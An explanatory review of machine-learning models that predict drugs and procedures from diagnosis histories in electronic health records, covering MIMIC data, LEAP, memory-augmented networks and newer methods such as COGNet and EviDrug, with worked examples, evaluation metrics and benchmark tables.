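# Predicting treatments from diagnosis histories in electronic health records: methods, risks and validation

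## What does a model learn when it predicts treatments from diagnoses?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures. Hospitals and clinics keep EHRs for patient care and billing, and over the past decade researchers have used large archives of them to train machine-learning models that predict treatment. These models take a patient's diagnosis history, meaning the diagnosis codes from each visit in order, and predict which drugs or procedures are most likely to appear next in the record. Researchers call the drug version of this task medication recommendation. The name can mislead because the models learn to predict what clinicians prescribed, whether or not another drug would have helped the patient more.

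### Records, visits and codes

*Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 84 studies, divides health records into structured data (codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, plus laboratory results and vital signs) and unstructured data (notes, images and physiological signals). Most treatment predictors use only the codes, which they process visit by visit. In hospital data, a visit is a whole admission, from arrival to discharge. The gaps between visits range from days to years.

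The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) supplies the diagnosis codes. In its tenth edition, E10 stands for type 1 diabetes, E11 for type 2 diabetes and F32 for a depressive episode, and further digits add detail. American hospitals code procedures with a companion ICD list. Hama and colleagues count more than 15,000 different ICD-10 codes in a single hospital database.

The National Drug Code (NDC) identifies a product on the American market, so one drug sold in several strengths and packages has many NDCs. The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification sorts drugs into nested groups. Torsemide, which makes the kidneys shed water, is in group C (cardiovascular system), within that in C03 (diuretics), and within that in C03C (high-ceiling diuretics), alongside furosemide and bumetanide. Before training, researchers commonly translate NDCs into four-character groups like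 C03C, which are ATC level 3, as Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019) did in *Order-free Medicine Combination Prediction with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*.

The translation reduces the number of possible answers from thousands to one or two hundred, but it loses clinical detail. Heparin and enoxaparin, two anticoagulants, share the code B01A, yet only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RxEval*. The translation also removes dose and route, so it can't distinguish low-dose oral methotrexate for arthritis from high-dose intravenous methotrexate for chemotherapy.

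### MIMIC and what it leaves out

Most of these models learn from MIMIC, a set of de-identified databases from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC is popular largely because researchers anywhere can use it after completing a training course and signing a data agreement. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) contains records of more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 223,452 had at least one hospital stay, for a total of 546,028 stays.

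These patients are very sick. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier release of the database, about a quarter of hospital admissions were of patients who died within a year. Model builders narrow the group further because their models need patients with a recorded history. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) required at least two usable admissions and kept 86,670 patients, fewer than two in five of those with any hospital stay.

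A model trained on MIMIC's *prescriptions* table learns from drug orders, including orders for drugs the patient never received. The table gives each order's start and stop time, drug name, NDC, dose and route. A separate table records the doses nurses gave, which they log by scanning barcodes, but the hospital only finished installing that system in 2016. In the older MIMIC-III, the *prescriptions* table does not show which orders a clinician later cancelled.

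Outpatient appointments are short, most prescriptions are for long-term conditions, and patients collect their drugs elsewhere. MIMIC contains little of this routine prescribing, which makes up most of medicine, so a model fitted to it learns little about it. *Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used data from an ambulatory care centre, and its algorithm for managing several conditions at once matched clinicians' prescriptions 71% of the time. Insurance claims cover a patient's care across many providers and show which prescriptions a pharmacy filled, but they usually lack test results, notes and the individual drugs given during a hospital stay.

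### The task, and one invented patient

Write D₁, D₂, … for the diagnoses of a patient's visits in order, and M₁, M₂, … for the treatments. To predict treatment at visit T, the model receives

D₁, M₁, D₂, M₂, …, D₍T−1₎, M₍T−1₎, D₍T₎

and must produce M₍T₎. Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2018), in *Dual Control Memory Augmented Neural Networks for Treatment Recommendations*, fed this to their model as one long string of codes, with one marker where each visit's diagnoses end and another where the visit ends. Li and colleagues instead write M₍T₎ as a row of zeros and ones, one position for each drug class, with a one wherever the record shows that class.

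Models differ in which patient records they use as input. *LEAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses only the current visit's diagnoses. *Learning Collective Medication Effects via Multi-level Abstraction for Medication Recommendation* (2026) calls such methods instance-based and those that use earlier visits longitudinal. *HADRec* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses at most three earlier visits and adds the current visit's procedures.

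An invented patient makes this concrete. Mrs Hale is 68 and has been in hospital twice.

| Visit | Diagnoses (ICD-10) | Recorded drugs (ATC level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| March | type 2 diabetes (E11), hypertension (I10) | metformin (A10B), lisinopril (C09A) |
| November | heart failure (I50), atrial fibrillation (I48), type 2 diabetes (E11) | torsemide (C03C), metoprolol (C07A), apixaban (B01A), lisinopril (C09A), glipizide (A10B) |

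The model takes both lists of diagnoses and the March drugs as input and predicts the November drugs. Her record is typical in two ways. She still had hypertension in November, but nobody coded it; Le and colleagues note that chronic conditions may go uncoded at some visits. Her doctors also replaced metformin with glipizide, a change that does not show at ATC level 3 because both drugs fall under A10B.

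Another problem is that the November diagnoses may include facts that the prescriber did not yet have (label leakage). According to the documentation of MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table, trained coders assign diagnoses at discharge, after reading the signed notes.

### What the training extracts

At its simplest, a model learns which diagnosis codes tend to appear with which drugs. Li and colleagues compute this association directly and use it as an input to their network. For a drug and a diagnosis code, they take the logarithm of the share of visits with the drug that include the code, and subtract the logarithm of the share of visits without the drug that include it. They add a small constant to the counts first so that rare pairs do not give infinite values.

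Suppose a hospital has 1,000 visits, and clinicians ordered a high-ceiling diuretic (class C03C) in 200 of them. Heart failure appears in 120 of those 200 visits and in 80 of the other 800. The shares are 0.60 and 0.10, the ratio is 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.8. Because this number is positive, Mrs Hale's heart failure code raises the score of C03C. Adding up the numbers for all her codes, separately for each drug class, gives a crude ranking of the classes.

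The model also learns to continue drugs the patient already takes. Li and colleagues give each drug one score for starting it and another for continuing it, and use the continuing score if the drug was in the previous prescription. For Mrs Hale, they would use the continuing score for lisinopril and the starting score for apixaban. On MIMIC-IV, earlier visits mattered more than the code–drug associations. Removing the patient's history lowered the model's Jaccard score, a measure of overlap between the predicted and recorded drugs, from 0.499 to 0.453, while removing the associations lowered it to 0.482.

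The model learns how clinicians at this hospital treated people whose records resemble Mrs Hale's. Neither pattern contains information about whether she got better.

### A set or a sequence?

The drugs a doctor prescribes have no meaningful order, so the natural output is a set. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) defines the goal as a predicted set "closely matching the true set", where "true" means recorded. *ReLMem* (2026) likewise prompts a language model for the complete set of ATC level-3 classes, not a ranked list of fixed length. The easiest way to produce a set is to estimate a probability for each drug class and keep every class above a threshold. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3.

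Treating each drug as a separate yes-or-no question ignores that drugs are often prescribed together. Wang, Ren and colleagues give the example of patients with the stomach infection *Helicobacter pylori*, who will very probably get antibiotics too if they are on an acid-suppressing drug. But with 201 drug classes, there are 2²⁰¹ possible sets, far too many to score one by one.

Zhang and colleagues got around this by building the set one drug at a time. Their model chooses a first drug given the diagnoses, then a second given the diagnoses and the first drug, and so on until it outputs a stop label. In symbols, the probability of the whole prescription Y given diagnoses X is a product of steps:

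p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | X, y₁) × p(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

A model that picks drugs one by one produces a treatment sequence, even if the researcher later discards the order. Wang, Ren and colleagues object that someone must choose the order of the drugs in the training examples in advance, and that different orders can give different results. Their own model also picks drugs one by one, but its reward is +1 for any drug in the recorded prescription and −1 for any other, regardless of the order.

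Le and colleagues disagree, arguing that treating the codes in an admission as a set loses real relations between them. How strong this argument is depends on what the recorded order means, which in MIMIC differs between diagnoses and drugs.

MIMIC lists diagnoses in order of billing priority, and the order affects what the hospital is paid, according to the MIMIC-III documentation. Billing rules fix some positions. In a patient with sepsis, for example, the infectious agent must come first and sepsis second. Further down the list, such as from the fifth code to the tenth, there may be no correct order. The first one or two codes probably carry some information about why the patient was in hospital, and the later ones very little.

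The order of drugs comes from their start dates. MIMIC-III gives only the day, so drugs started on the same day have no order, and Le and colleagues kept only the first drug of each day to represent that day. Across days, timing seems to matter a good deal. Chen and colleagues compared the drug sets that clinicians prescribed at different moments of the same MIMIC-IV admission and found an average Jaccard score of only 0.054, which means the sets barely overlap. Most models merge all of these prescriptions into one set for the whole stay. Wang, Ren and colleagues avoided some of this mixing by predicting only the drugs from the first 24 hours.

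### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a model predicts four drug classes for Mrs Hale's November visit: lisinopril's (C09A), the diabetes drugs (A10B), the high-ceiling diuretics (C03C) and potassium supplements (A12B). The record has five. Three classes appear in both lists. The potassium is an extra, and the model has missed the beta blocker (C07A) and the anticoagulant (B01A). The usual scores are:

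- Precision, the fraction of predicted drugs that are in the record: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.
- Recall, the fraction of recorded drugs that the model predicted: 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60.
- F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67.
- Jaccard, the number of drugs in both lists divided by the number in either: 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50.

High precision alone is easy to achieve. A model that only repeated the two March classes would have a precision of 1.0, but its recall and Jaccard score would both be 0.40. All four measures ignore order, and Le and colleagues used two of them, precision and Jaccard, to grade models that output sequences.

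Researchers compute the scores for each patient and then average them. The prediction for Mrs Hale is about as good as those of current models. On 17,334 test patients from MIMIC-IV, the model of Li and colleagues averaged an F1 of 0.645 and a Jaccard score of 0.499, ahead of the twelve published methods they compared it with. Procedures look harder to predict than drugs. Le and colleagues' model reached a Jaccard score of 0.556 for drugs, on their simplified one-drug-a-day task, and 0.221 for procedures.

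### Three uses for the same prediction

One use of such a model is to fill gaps in a drug list. If Mrs Hale arrives at another hospital with a list that lacks apixaban, the model can flag that patients with her history usually take an anticoagulant, and a nurse can ask her about it. Past records are the right data to learn from here because the aim is to find out what she already takes. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this task from recommending drugs. In their account, an earlier model by Bajor and Lasko predicts whether a patient is using a drug but does not recommend a combination.

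Another use is to suggest orders to a clinician, who accepts, changes or ignores them. Most of the research is meant for this use. Wang, Ren and colleagues, for example, describe their aim as assisting doctors. The last use is to let the system prescribe without a clinician, sending its output straight to the pharmacy.

A clinician can correct a wrong guess about a patient's drug list by asking the patient, and can refuse a wrong treatment suggestion. When the system prescribes alone, nobody is in a position to catch an error before the patient takes the drug.

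## How does a neural network turn a list of diagnoses into a treatment sequence?

Adding up code–drug associations one diagnosis at a time ignores how one diagnosis can change the right treatment for another. Zhang and colleagues note that clinicians prescribe paroxetine and quetiapine for depression, but both drugs can cause weight gain, which makes them poor choices for a depressed patient with obesity. Between 2015 and 2018, several groups turned to neural networks, which can learn how diagnoses interact. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train it by feeding in past cases, comparing its output with the recorded treatment and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

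Most of the methods came from language processing, where neural networks already predicted the next word of a text and translated sentences. The medical versions use codes instead of words.

### Doctor AI: forecasting the next visit

*Doctor AI* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2015) presents a network that predicts, after every visit, the diagnoses and drug classes of the patient's next visit and the time until it happens. The study used eight years of records from Sutter Palo Alto Medical Foundation, a large primary-care and specialist practice, covering 263,706 patients with about 55 visits each and about three codes per visit.

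The input for one visit is a row of almost 40,000 zeros and ones, one for each code. The network multiplies this row by a table of weights to get a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. Choi and colleagues got slightly better forecasts when they filled the table in advance with Skip-gram, an algorithm that gives similar numbers to words that tend to have the same neighbours. On the Sutter records, Skip-gram placed hypertension, obesity and high blood lipids close together, and further from pneumonia and bronchitis.

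The next part is a recurrent network, which processes the visits in order. It keeps a list of 2,000 numbers, the hidden state, as a running summary of the patient, and updates each number at every visit:

new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate value

The network computes the candidate from the current visit and the old state. It also computes z, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to keep. If the old value is 0.8, the candidate is −0.2 and z is 0.9, the new value is 0.70, so this visit barely changes it. Each of the 2,000 numbers has its own z, so the trace of a chronic disease can persist while that of a chest infection fades. This design is called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), and the later models in this section use it or a close variant.

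The network forecasts the next visit by multiplying the hidden state by one more table of weights, which gives a score for each of 1,183 diagnosis groups and 595 drug classes. In Choi and colleagues' best networks, the 10 highest-scoring drug classes included about 68% of the next visit's drug classes, and the top 30 included about 85%.

A simple rule that listed the drug classes the patient had received most often found 63% of the correct classes with 10 guesses, ahead of logistic regression at 46%. With 30 guesses it reached only 70%, probably because it can never include a drug that is new to the patient. The recurrent network's lead at 30 guesses therefore comes largely from new drugs. Thirty guesses is also generous, since at least 27 of them are wrong if a visit has three drug classes.

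Choi and colleagues also fed the network two artificial patients, each with 200 identical visits. One had only the code for hypertension, and the other only the code for Klinefelter's syndrome, a rare chromosomal condition. The forecasts for the hypertension patient soon narrowed to a specific set of diagnoses, while those for the Klinefelter's patient stayed spread out and consisted mostly of codes that are common in everyone.

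Unlike medication recommendation, Doctor AI makes its forecast before the next visit's diagnoses exist. For Mrs Hale, the invented patient from the previous section, it would have to forecast both November's heart failure and the drugs for it from her March records. It also scores each drug separately, so choosing one drug doesn't affect whether it chooses another.

### Errors that may be gaps in the record

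In *Predicting Medications from Diagnostic Codes with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bajor and Lasko (2017) aimed to correct the drug lists in medical records. They cite estimates that up to half of these lists omit a drug the patient is taking, and that up to a quarter of the drugs patients take are missing from their lists. Their network, also a GRU, processes the last 100 billing codes in a record and predicts which therapeutic classes of drugs the patient is currently taking.

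It reached a micro-averaged AUC of 0.93. If we pick a listed drug class and an unlisted one at random, from any patients, the listed class has the higher score 93% of the time. This somewhat overstates how well a model performs, since simply giving common classes high scores already puts many pairs in the right order. Zhang and colleagues found that a plain network could get a nearly perfect AUC without solving the hard part, deciding where each patient's list should end.

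When Bajor and Lasko reviewed individual cases, many of the predictions counted as errors looked like drugs or billing codes missing from the record. If Mrs Hale takes apixaban but her list omits it, a model that correctly predicts an anticoagulant for her is marked wrong. The same omission also harms training, because it counts as evidence that patients like her do not take anticoagulants. Bajor and Lasko judged these omissions "likely" from the records, which is weaker evidence than asking the patients.

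### LEAP: choosing one drug at a time

LEAP, the 2017 model by Zhang and colleagues, uses a GRU to build a prescription one drug at a time from the diagnoses of a single visit. The GRU's hidden state summarises the drugs prescribed so far.

1. The network looks up an embedding for every diagnosis code and for the drug it chose last. At the first step, a start label stands in for the drug.
2. It gives each diagnosis a score, computed from the diagnosis embedding and the hidden state, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. This is attention, a technique from machine translation, where it links each output word to the relevant input words.
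3. It adds up the diagnosis embeddings in proportion to their weights, and updates the hidden state using this sum and the last drug's embedding.
4. From the new hidden state it computes a probability for every drug and for a stop label, END. If END wins, the prescription is complete.

The network uses the softmax function for the conversions in parts 2 and 4. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the final values are positive and add up to 1.

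In this example, Mrs Hale has heart failure, atrial fibrillation and type 2 diabetes at her November visit, and the network has already chosen a high-ceiling diuretic (C03C). The numbers below are invented, and each embedding has two numbers, though real ones have many more.

| Diagnosis | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 3) |
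| Type 2 diabetes | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (−2, 1) |
| Heart failure | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (2, 0) |

Heart failure has a low score here because the hidden state already reflects the diuretic. The weighted sum is

0.67 × (0, 3) + 0.24 × (−2, 1) + 0.09 × (2, 0) = (−0.30, 2.25)

which lies close to the embedding for atrial fibrillation. The GRU combines this with the embedding of C03C and the old hidden state. Suppose the new state gives a score of 3 to anticoagulants (B01A), 2 to beta blockers (C07A), 1 to the diabetes drugs (A10B) and 0 to END, and that every other class scores too low to matter. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The anticoagulant goes into the prescription, and the next step starts with B01A as the last drug.

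During training, the network goes through the same steps with the recorded prescription. Zhang and colleagues adjust its weights to raise the probability of each recorded drug, given the recorded drugs before it.

### Beam search

Taking the most probable drug at every step can miss the most probable prescription. Suppose C03C has a probability of 0.45 at the first step and C07A has 0.40, and the probability of B01A at the second step is 0.64 after C03C and 0.80 after C07A. Choosing C03C and then B01A gives 0.45 × 0.64 = 0.29, while choosing C07A and then B01A gives 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. A search that keeps only C03C at the first step would miss the more probable sequence.

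With hundreds of drugs, there are too many possible paths to try them all. Beam search keeps a small fixed number of the most probable unfinished paths, for instance two. It extends each with its most probable next drugs and again keeps only the best two. When a path reaches END, it moves to a list of finished candidates. The search stops once every unfinished path is less probable than the finished ones, because adding a drug can only lower a path's probability.

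### The order of the drugs

Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of ordering the drugs in the training examples: most frequent first, rarest first, alphabetical, and a new random shuffle for each example. Putting frequent drugs first did badly on both datasets, which they attribute to frequent drugs crowding out more informative ones. The model learned quickly at the start when the rarest drugs came first, but random shuffling gave the best final results despite slower learning.

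That result undercuts the LEAP paper's claim that the model lists drugs in order of importance. After training on shuffled lists, the model is most likely to start with a drug that appears in nearly every prescription for similar patients, particularly the short prescriptions. A drug's position reflects how predictable it is, and contains no information about its clinical importance or about which drug the doctor started first.

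Shuffling can also lead beam search to return too few drugs. Suppose that, among patients with identical diagnoses, 40% received drug A alone and 60% received A, B and C. The path "A, END" has a probability of 0.40, but the six possible orders of the three drugs share the other 0.60, so each has only 0.10. Beam search returns A alone, although most of these patients received three drugs. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found that their basic model tended to leave prescriptions incomplete.

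Zhang and colleagues fixed this with a second round of training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each complete output. Here the reward is the Jaccard score between the model's set and the recorded set, or zero if the model's set contains a known dangerous interaction. This reward ignores order. In the invented case, the average reward would be 0.60 for A alone and 0.73 for the full set, so training would push the model towards all three drugs. In one of their real examples, a patient had a depressive disorder, acute bronchitis and an unsteady gait. The basic model listed only an antibiotic, but after the second round it added a cough medicine and the antidepressant paroxetine.

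### LEAP's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested LEAP on MIMIC-III and on records of 258,000 Sutter patients aged 50 to 90. They included only visits with more than two diagnosis codes and kept only the 2,000 most common codes. They grouped drugs using the Generic Product Identifier, another nested code system, at a coarse level with 93 groups and a finer level with 982. The table gives average Jaccard scores.

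| Method | Sutter, 93 groups | Sutter, 982 groups | MIMIC-III, 93 groups | MIMIC-III, 982 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug per disease from an indication list | 0.321 | 0.277 | 0.275 | 0.235 |
| Most frequent drugs for each disease | 0.428 | 0.318 | 0.261 | 0.262 |
| Classifier chains | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.462 | 0.320 |
| Plain neural network with a threshold | 0.491 | 0.374 | 0.490 | 0.334 |
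| LEAP before reinforcement learning | 0.527 | 0.394 | 0.511 | 0.387 |
| LEAP | 0.534 | 0.407 | 0.558 | 0.434 |

Classifier chains predict drugs through a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, using each answer as input to the next question. The plain network scores every drug in one pass. Zhang and colleagues describe LEAP as more than 10% better than other methods on both datasets. Compared with the plain network, this is true only on MIMIC-III, where LEAP is 30% better with the finer groups. On the Sutter data it is about 9% better. Sutter visits average fewer than two drugs each, so modelling how drugs go together can add little there. Reinforcement learning also helped more on MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care, adding 12% with the finer groups compared with 3% on the Sutter data.

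A clinician also graded 100 prescriptions from each method on a scale of 0 to 2, based on how many of the diagnoses the drugs covered and whether any of the drugs interacted. LEAP scored highest. This is weak support, because the grader, Robert Chen, co-wrote the LEAP paper and was still in medical training at the time. The scale also favours prescriptions that treat every listed diagnosis, which is not always good medicine.

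LEAP's main limitation is that it has no access to earlier visits. For Mrs Hale, it would miss the March record, the only one with a code for her hypertension. It could still predict lisinopril from her heart failure, which doctors often treat with the same drug. But if a patient took a drug only for a condition that was not coded at the current visit, LEAP would have no relevant diagnosis to predict it from.

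### Reading the whole history into a memory

The 2018 model by Le and colleagues does use the earlier visits. It builds on the sequence-to-sequence network, the standard design for machine translation at the time. In this design, an encoder processes the input from beginning to end, and a decoder starts from the encoder's final hidden state and produces the output item by item. LEAP has a similar decoder but no recurrent encoder, because it treats the diagnoses as an unordered set.

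In the plain version of this design, the whole record must fit into one fixed-size hidden state. Le and colleagues added an external memory, using the design of Graves and colleagues' 2016 differentiable neural computer. Their memory is a table with 128 rows of 128 numbers each. The encoder writes to the table for every input code, either updating a row whose contents resemble what it is processing or using a row that is mostly free. To read from the table, the network can look for similar contents or move from the row it has just read to the row written just before or after it.

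The original neural computer uses a single recurrent network for both input and output. Le and colleagues used separate networks as encoder and decoder, so that each could learn its own way of using the memory. They also made the memory read-only for the decoder. No new information about the patient arrives while the model is producing treatments, so anything the decoder wrote could only disturb what the encoder had stored. At each step, the decoder takes the last treatment it produced and what it reads from the memory, and outputs the next treatment, until it produces the symbol that ends the admission.

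The changes were first tested on an artificial puzzle. The input is a list of odd numbers. The first half of the output doubles the corresponding inputs, and each number in the second half is the previous output plus two. For the input 11, 7, 25, 39, 31, 1, 13, the correct output is 22, 14, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58. The puzzle imitates prescribing, in which some treatments follow from diagnoses and others from treatments already given. The error is the number of edits needed to correct the output, as a share of its length. The original neural computer had an error of 0.267. Making the memory read-only during output reduced the error to 0.250, using separate networks reduced it to 0.161, and making both changes reduced it to 0.082. A plain sequence-to-sequence network had an error of 0.679.

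On MIMIC-III the Jaccard scores were as follows.

| Method | Drugs | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.311 | 0.185 |
| Random forest | 0.405 | 0.199 |
| Plain sequence-to-sequence network | 0.138 | 0.196 |
| The same with attention | 0.142 | 0.204 |
| Original neural computer | 0.529 | 0.214 |
| Le and colleagues' model | 0.556 | 0.221 |

A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, and in this test it received the codes without their order. For procedures, all six methods are within 0.04 of each other. For drugs, the plain sequence-to-sequence network does far worse than methods that ignore order, and the memory models do far better.

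Le and colleagues attribute the collapse to output length, since an admission in their data averages 11.4 drugs but only 4.7 procedures. Length can't be the full explanation, because attention gives the decoder direct access to every input code, and adding it raised the score by only 0.004. The dataset was also small, with 5,620 patients and 2,446 different drug codes, so the network may have had too few examples to learn rare codes and long outputs together.

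### What one drug a day does to the scores

Le and colleagues shortened the lists by keeping only the first drug of each day, which changes what the model has to predict. If Mrs Hale's doctors had started torsemide, metoprolol and apixaban on the same day, the target would contain only one of them, and a model that named all three would lose points for the other two. A Jaccard score of 0.556 therefore does not mean the model recovers half of what a patient received.

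MIMIC-III records only the day of an order, so "first" probably means the first row for that day in the table. If the hospital's software sorted the rows by some rule, the model could raise its score by learning that rule, which has nothing to do with medicine.

They also kept only patients with more than one admission, about one in eight patients in MIMIC-III. People who return to hospital tend to have chronic diseases and stay on the same drugs, so the earlier treatments in the input are a strong clue to later ones. This suits a model with a large memory. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model would do for first-time patients, who have no history to store.

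All six methods in the table were tested on the same patients and predicted the same target, so their ranking is more informative than their scores. Le and colleagues report no repeated runs, however, so even the ranking is uncertain where scores are close, and the gap between 0.529 and 0.556 is hard to interpret. They also did not run LEAP on their data. LEAP scored 0.434 on MIMIC-III when predicting all the drugs of a visit, classified into 982 groups, while their model predicted one drug a day from 2,446 codes, so the two models' scores do not show which is better.

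*Dual Memory Neural Computer for Asynchronous Two-view Sequential Learning* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2018), a companion study by the same researchers, shows how much the preparation matters. It also used MIMIC-III, but included patients with a single admission, for a total of 34,594 people. It kept the 300 most common of 4,781 drug types, and the network output all of a patient's drugs in one step, as a set. With this setup, an ordinary recurrent network reached an F1 score of 72.1 out of 100, slightly ahead of logistic regression at 70.3. The best memory model, which stores diagnoses and procedures in separate tables, reached 73.4.

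The scores no longer collapsed, and the memory model's lead over logistic regression had shrunk to about three points. Several things changed at once, so the experiment does not isolate a cause, but it suggests that the very low scores came from producing long lists of rare codes one at a time and that recurrent networks can handle diagnosis codes well enough.

Newer papers, such as *HiRef* (2025), still compare their models with LEAP. But generating drugs one at a time has practical drawbacks. When researchers reran LEAP for *SafeDrug* (2021), they had to cap its prescriptions at 20 drugs. Most later models score all drugs at once and select those above a threshold. Of the twelve published methods that Li and colleagues compared in 2026, only COGNet kept its own way of generating the list, and it was by far the slowest, at about 90 milliseconds per patient.

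## What do longer histories, larger datasets and language models add?

LEAP did not use earlier visits, and the memory network of Le and colleagues learned from only 5,620 patients. Later researchers built models that reuse a patient's past prescriptions directly, trained others on the records of more than a hundred million people, and gave language models clinical notes, which contain information that codes leave out. Most of these researchers call their models' output a recommendation. The groups with the largest datasets call theirs a prediction or a simulation, because their models forecast the whole course of care, not only drugs.

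### Reusing past prescriptions

Patients who return to hospital often get drugs they have had before. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation*, found that in most MIMIC-III visits a large share of the prescribed drugs had appeared in the patient's earlier visits. The drug lists from earlier stays are also often long. Of the 17,334 MIMIC-IV patients on whom Li and colleagues tested their model, 13,608 had at least 11 drug classes on the list from their previous stay.

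GAMENet (Shang et al., 2019) keeps a memory of the patient's earlier visits, storing a numerical summary of the patient's condition and the recorded drugs for each one. At a new visit, the network compares the current condition with the stored summaries and gives more weight to drugs from the visits that match best. GAMENet also uses two graphs. One links drugs that clinicians have prescribed together, and the other links drugs that interact.

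MICRON (2021), by Yang and colleagues, updates the last prescription. The network computes how the patient's condition has changed since the previous visit and uses that change to predict which drugs to add or remove. Mrs Hale developed heart failure and atrial fibrillation between March and November, so MICRON would have to add a diuretic, a beta blocker and an anticoagulant, and keep lisinopril and the diabetes drugs unchanged.

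Wu and colleagues' own model, COGNet, builds a prescription one drug at a time, as LEAP does, but mixes two probabilities at each step. The first is predicted from the current diagnoses, the procedures and the drugs already on the list. The second is the probability of copying a drug from the patient's past prescriptions. To compute the second, the network scores each earlier visit by how closely its diagnoses and procedures resemble the current ones, and scores each drug in those visits against a running summary of the new prescription. A drug gets a high copying probability if both scores are high.

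Suppose Mrs Hale returns in February with heart failure. This visit resembles November's more than March's, so torsemide might get a copying probability of 0.50. If ordinary prediction gives it 0.30 and the network puts a weight of 0.7 on copying, its final probability is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.44. Spironolactone, another heart failure drug, is not in her history, so its copying probability is zero. Even if ordinary prediction gives it 0.60, its final probability is only 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how copying favours drugs already in a patient's history.

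### EviDrug: adding similar patients

EviDrug, the November 2026 model by Li and colleagues, combines a patient's own history with other patients' records. The network weights the patient's earlier visits by how recent they are and how much they resemble the current one, then computes separate scores for starting and continuing a drug. These scores give an initial probability for each drug class.

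The model then searches the training records for similar cases. Each stored case consists of two consecutive visits by another patient, with the drugs recorded at the later one. The search favours cases whose codes overlap with the current patient's and whose codes changed in a similar way since the visit before. A similar patient's prescription can still include drugs that don't suit the current patient, so the network weighs the cases separately for each drug. It combines the result with the first probability:

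combined probability = (p + s × c) ÷ (1 + s)

Here p is the first probability and c is the weighted share of similar cases that include the drug. The network computes s, a number between 0 and 4 that sets how much the similar cases count. If Mrs Hale's own record gives p = 0.50 for anticoagulants, with c = 0.80 and s = 0.5, the result is (0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.60. If the search finds no similar cases, the probability stays at 0.50.

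The last part of the network corrects these probabilities, mainly with the code–drug associations that Li and colleagues count in the training data. It can multiply or divide a drug's odds by at most e², about 7.4. For example, it can raise a probability of 0.05 to at most 0.28, which is still below the model's threshold of 0.3. The correction can therefore change the prediction only for borderline drugs. A further training stage penalises drug interactions.

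### EviDrug's gains and where they arise

Li and colleagues tested EviDrug on MIMIC-IV and two smaller intensive-care databases. The NWICU data, from Northwestern in the United States, included 12,492 patients with diagnoses but no procedure codes. The SICdb data, from Salzburg in Austria, included 3,898 patients with only a main diagnosis for each stay. SICdb lists the drugs patients received, while the other two databases list the drugs ordered. The table gives average Jaccard scores for EviDrug and five of the twelve methods they compared it with. These include RETAIN, a 2016 network that uses attention to weigh earlier visits, and SSPNet, a 2025 method that was the strongest of the twelve.

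| Method | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN (2016) | 0.433 | 0.350 | 0.452 |
| GAMENet (2019) | 0.419 | 0.352 | 0.441 |
| MICRON (2021) | 0.434 | 0.333 | 0.457 |
| COGNet (2022) | 0.425 | 0.386 | 0.469 |
| SSPNet (2025) | 0.473 | 0.421 | 0.477 |
| EviDrug (2026) | 0.499 | 0.452 | 0.495 |

GAMENet, MICRON and COGNet do no better than RETAIN on MIMIC-IV, although they were designed to reuse prescriptions. Only SSPNet and EviDrug show clear progress. These results may understate how well the older methods can perform, because Li and colleagues ran each of them once, with its documented training settings, on datasets it had not been tuned for.

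EviDrug leads SSPNet by 0.026 on MIMIC-IV, 0.030 on NWICU and 0.018 on SICdb. These leads are several times larger than the variation between EviDrug's three training runs. Part of the lead seems to come from how many drugs each model lists. When Li and colleagues made both models list the same number of drugs, EviDrug's F1 lead fell from 0.022 to 0.009 on MIMIC-IV but hardly changed on SICdb.

They also scored drug classes that had appeared in the patient's earlier records (continued) separately from those that had not (new). The table gives F1 scores for both groups.

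| Dataset | SSPNet, continued | EviDrug, continued | SSPNet, new | EviDrug, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.447 | 0.463 |
| NWICU | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.393 | 0.403 |
| SICdb | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.431 | 0.448 |

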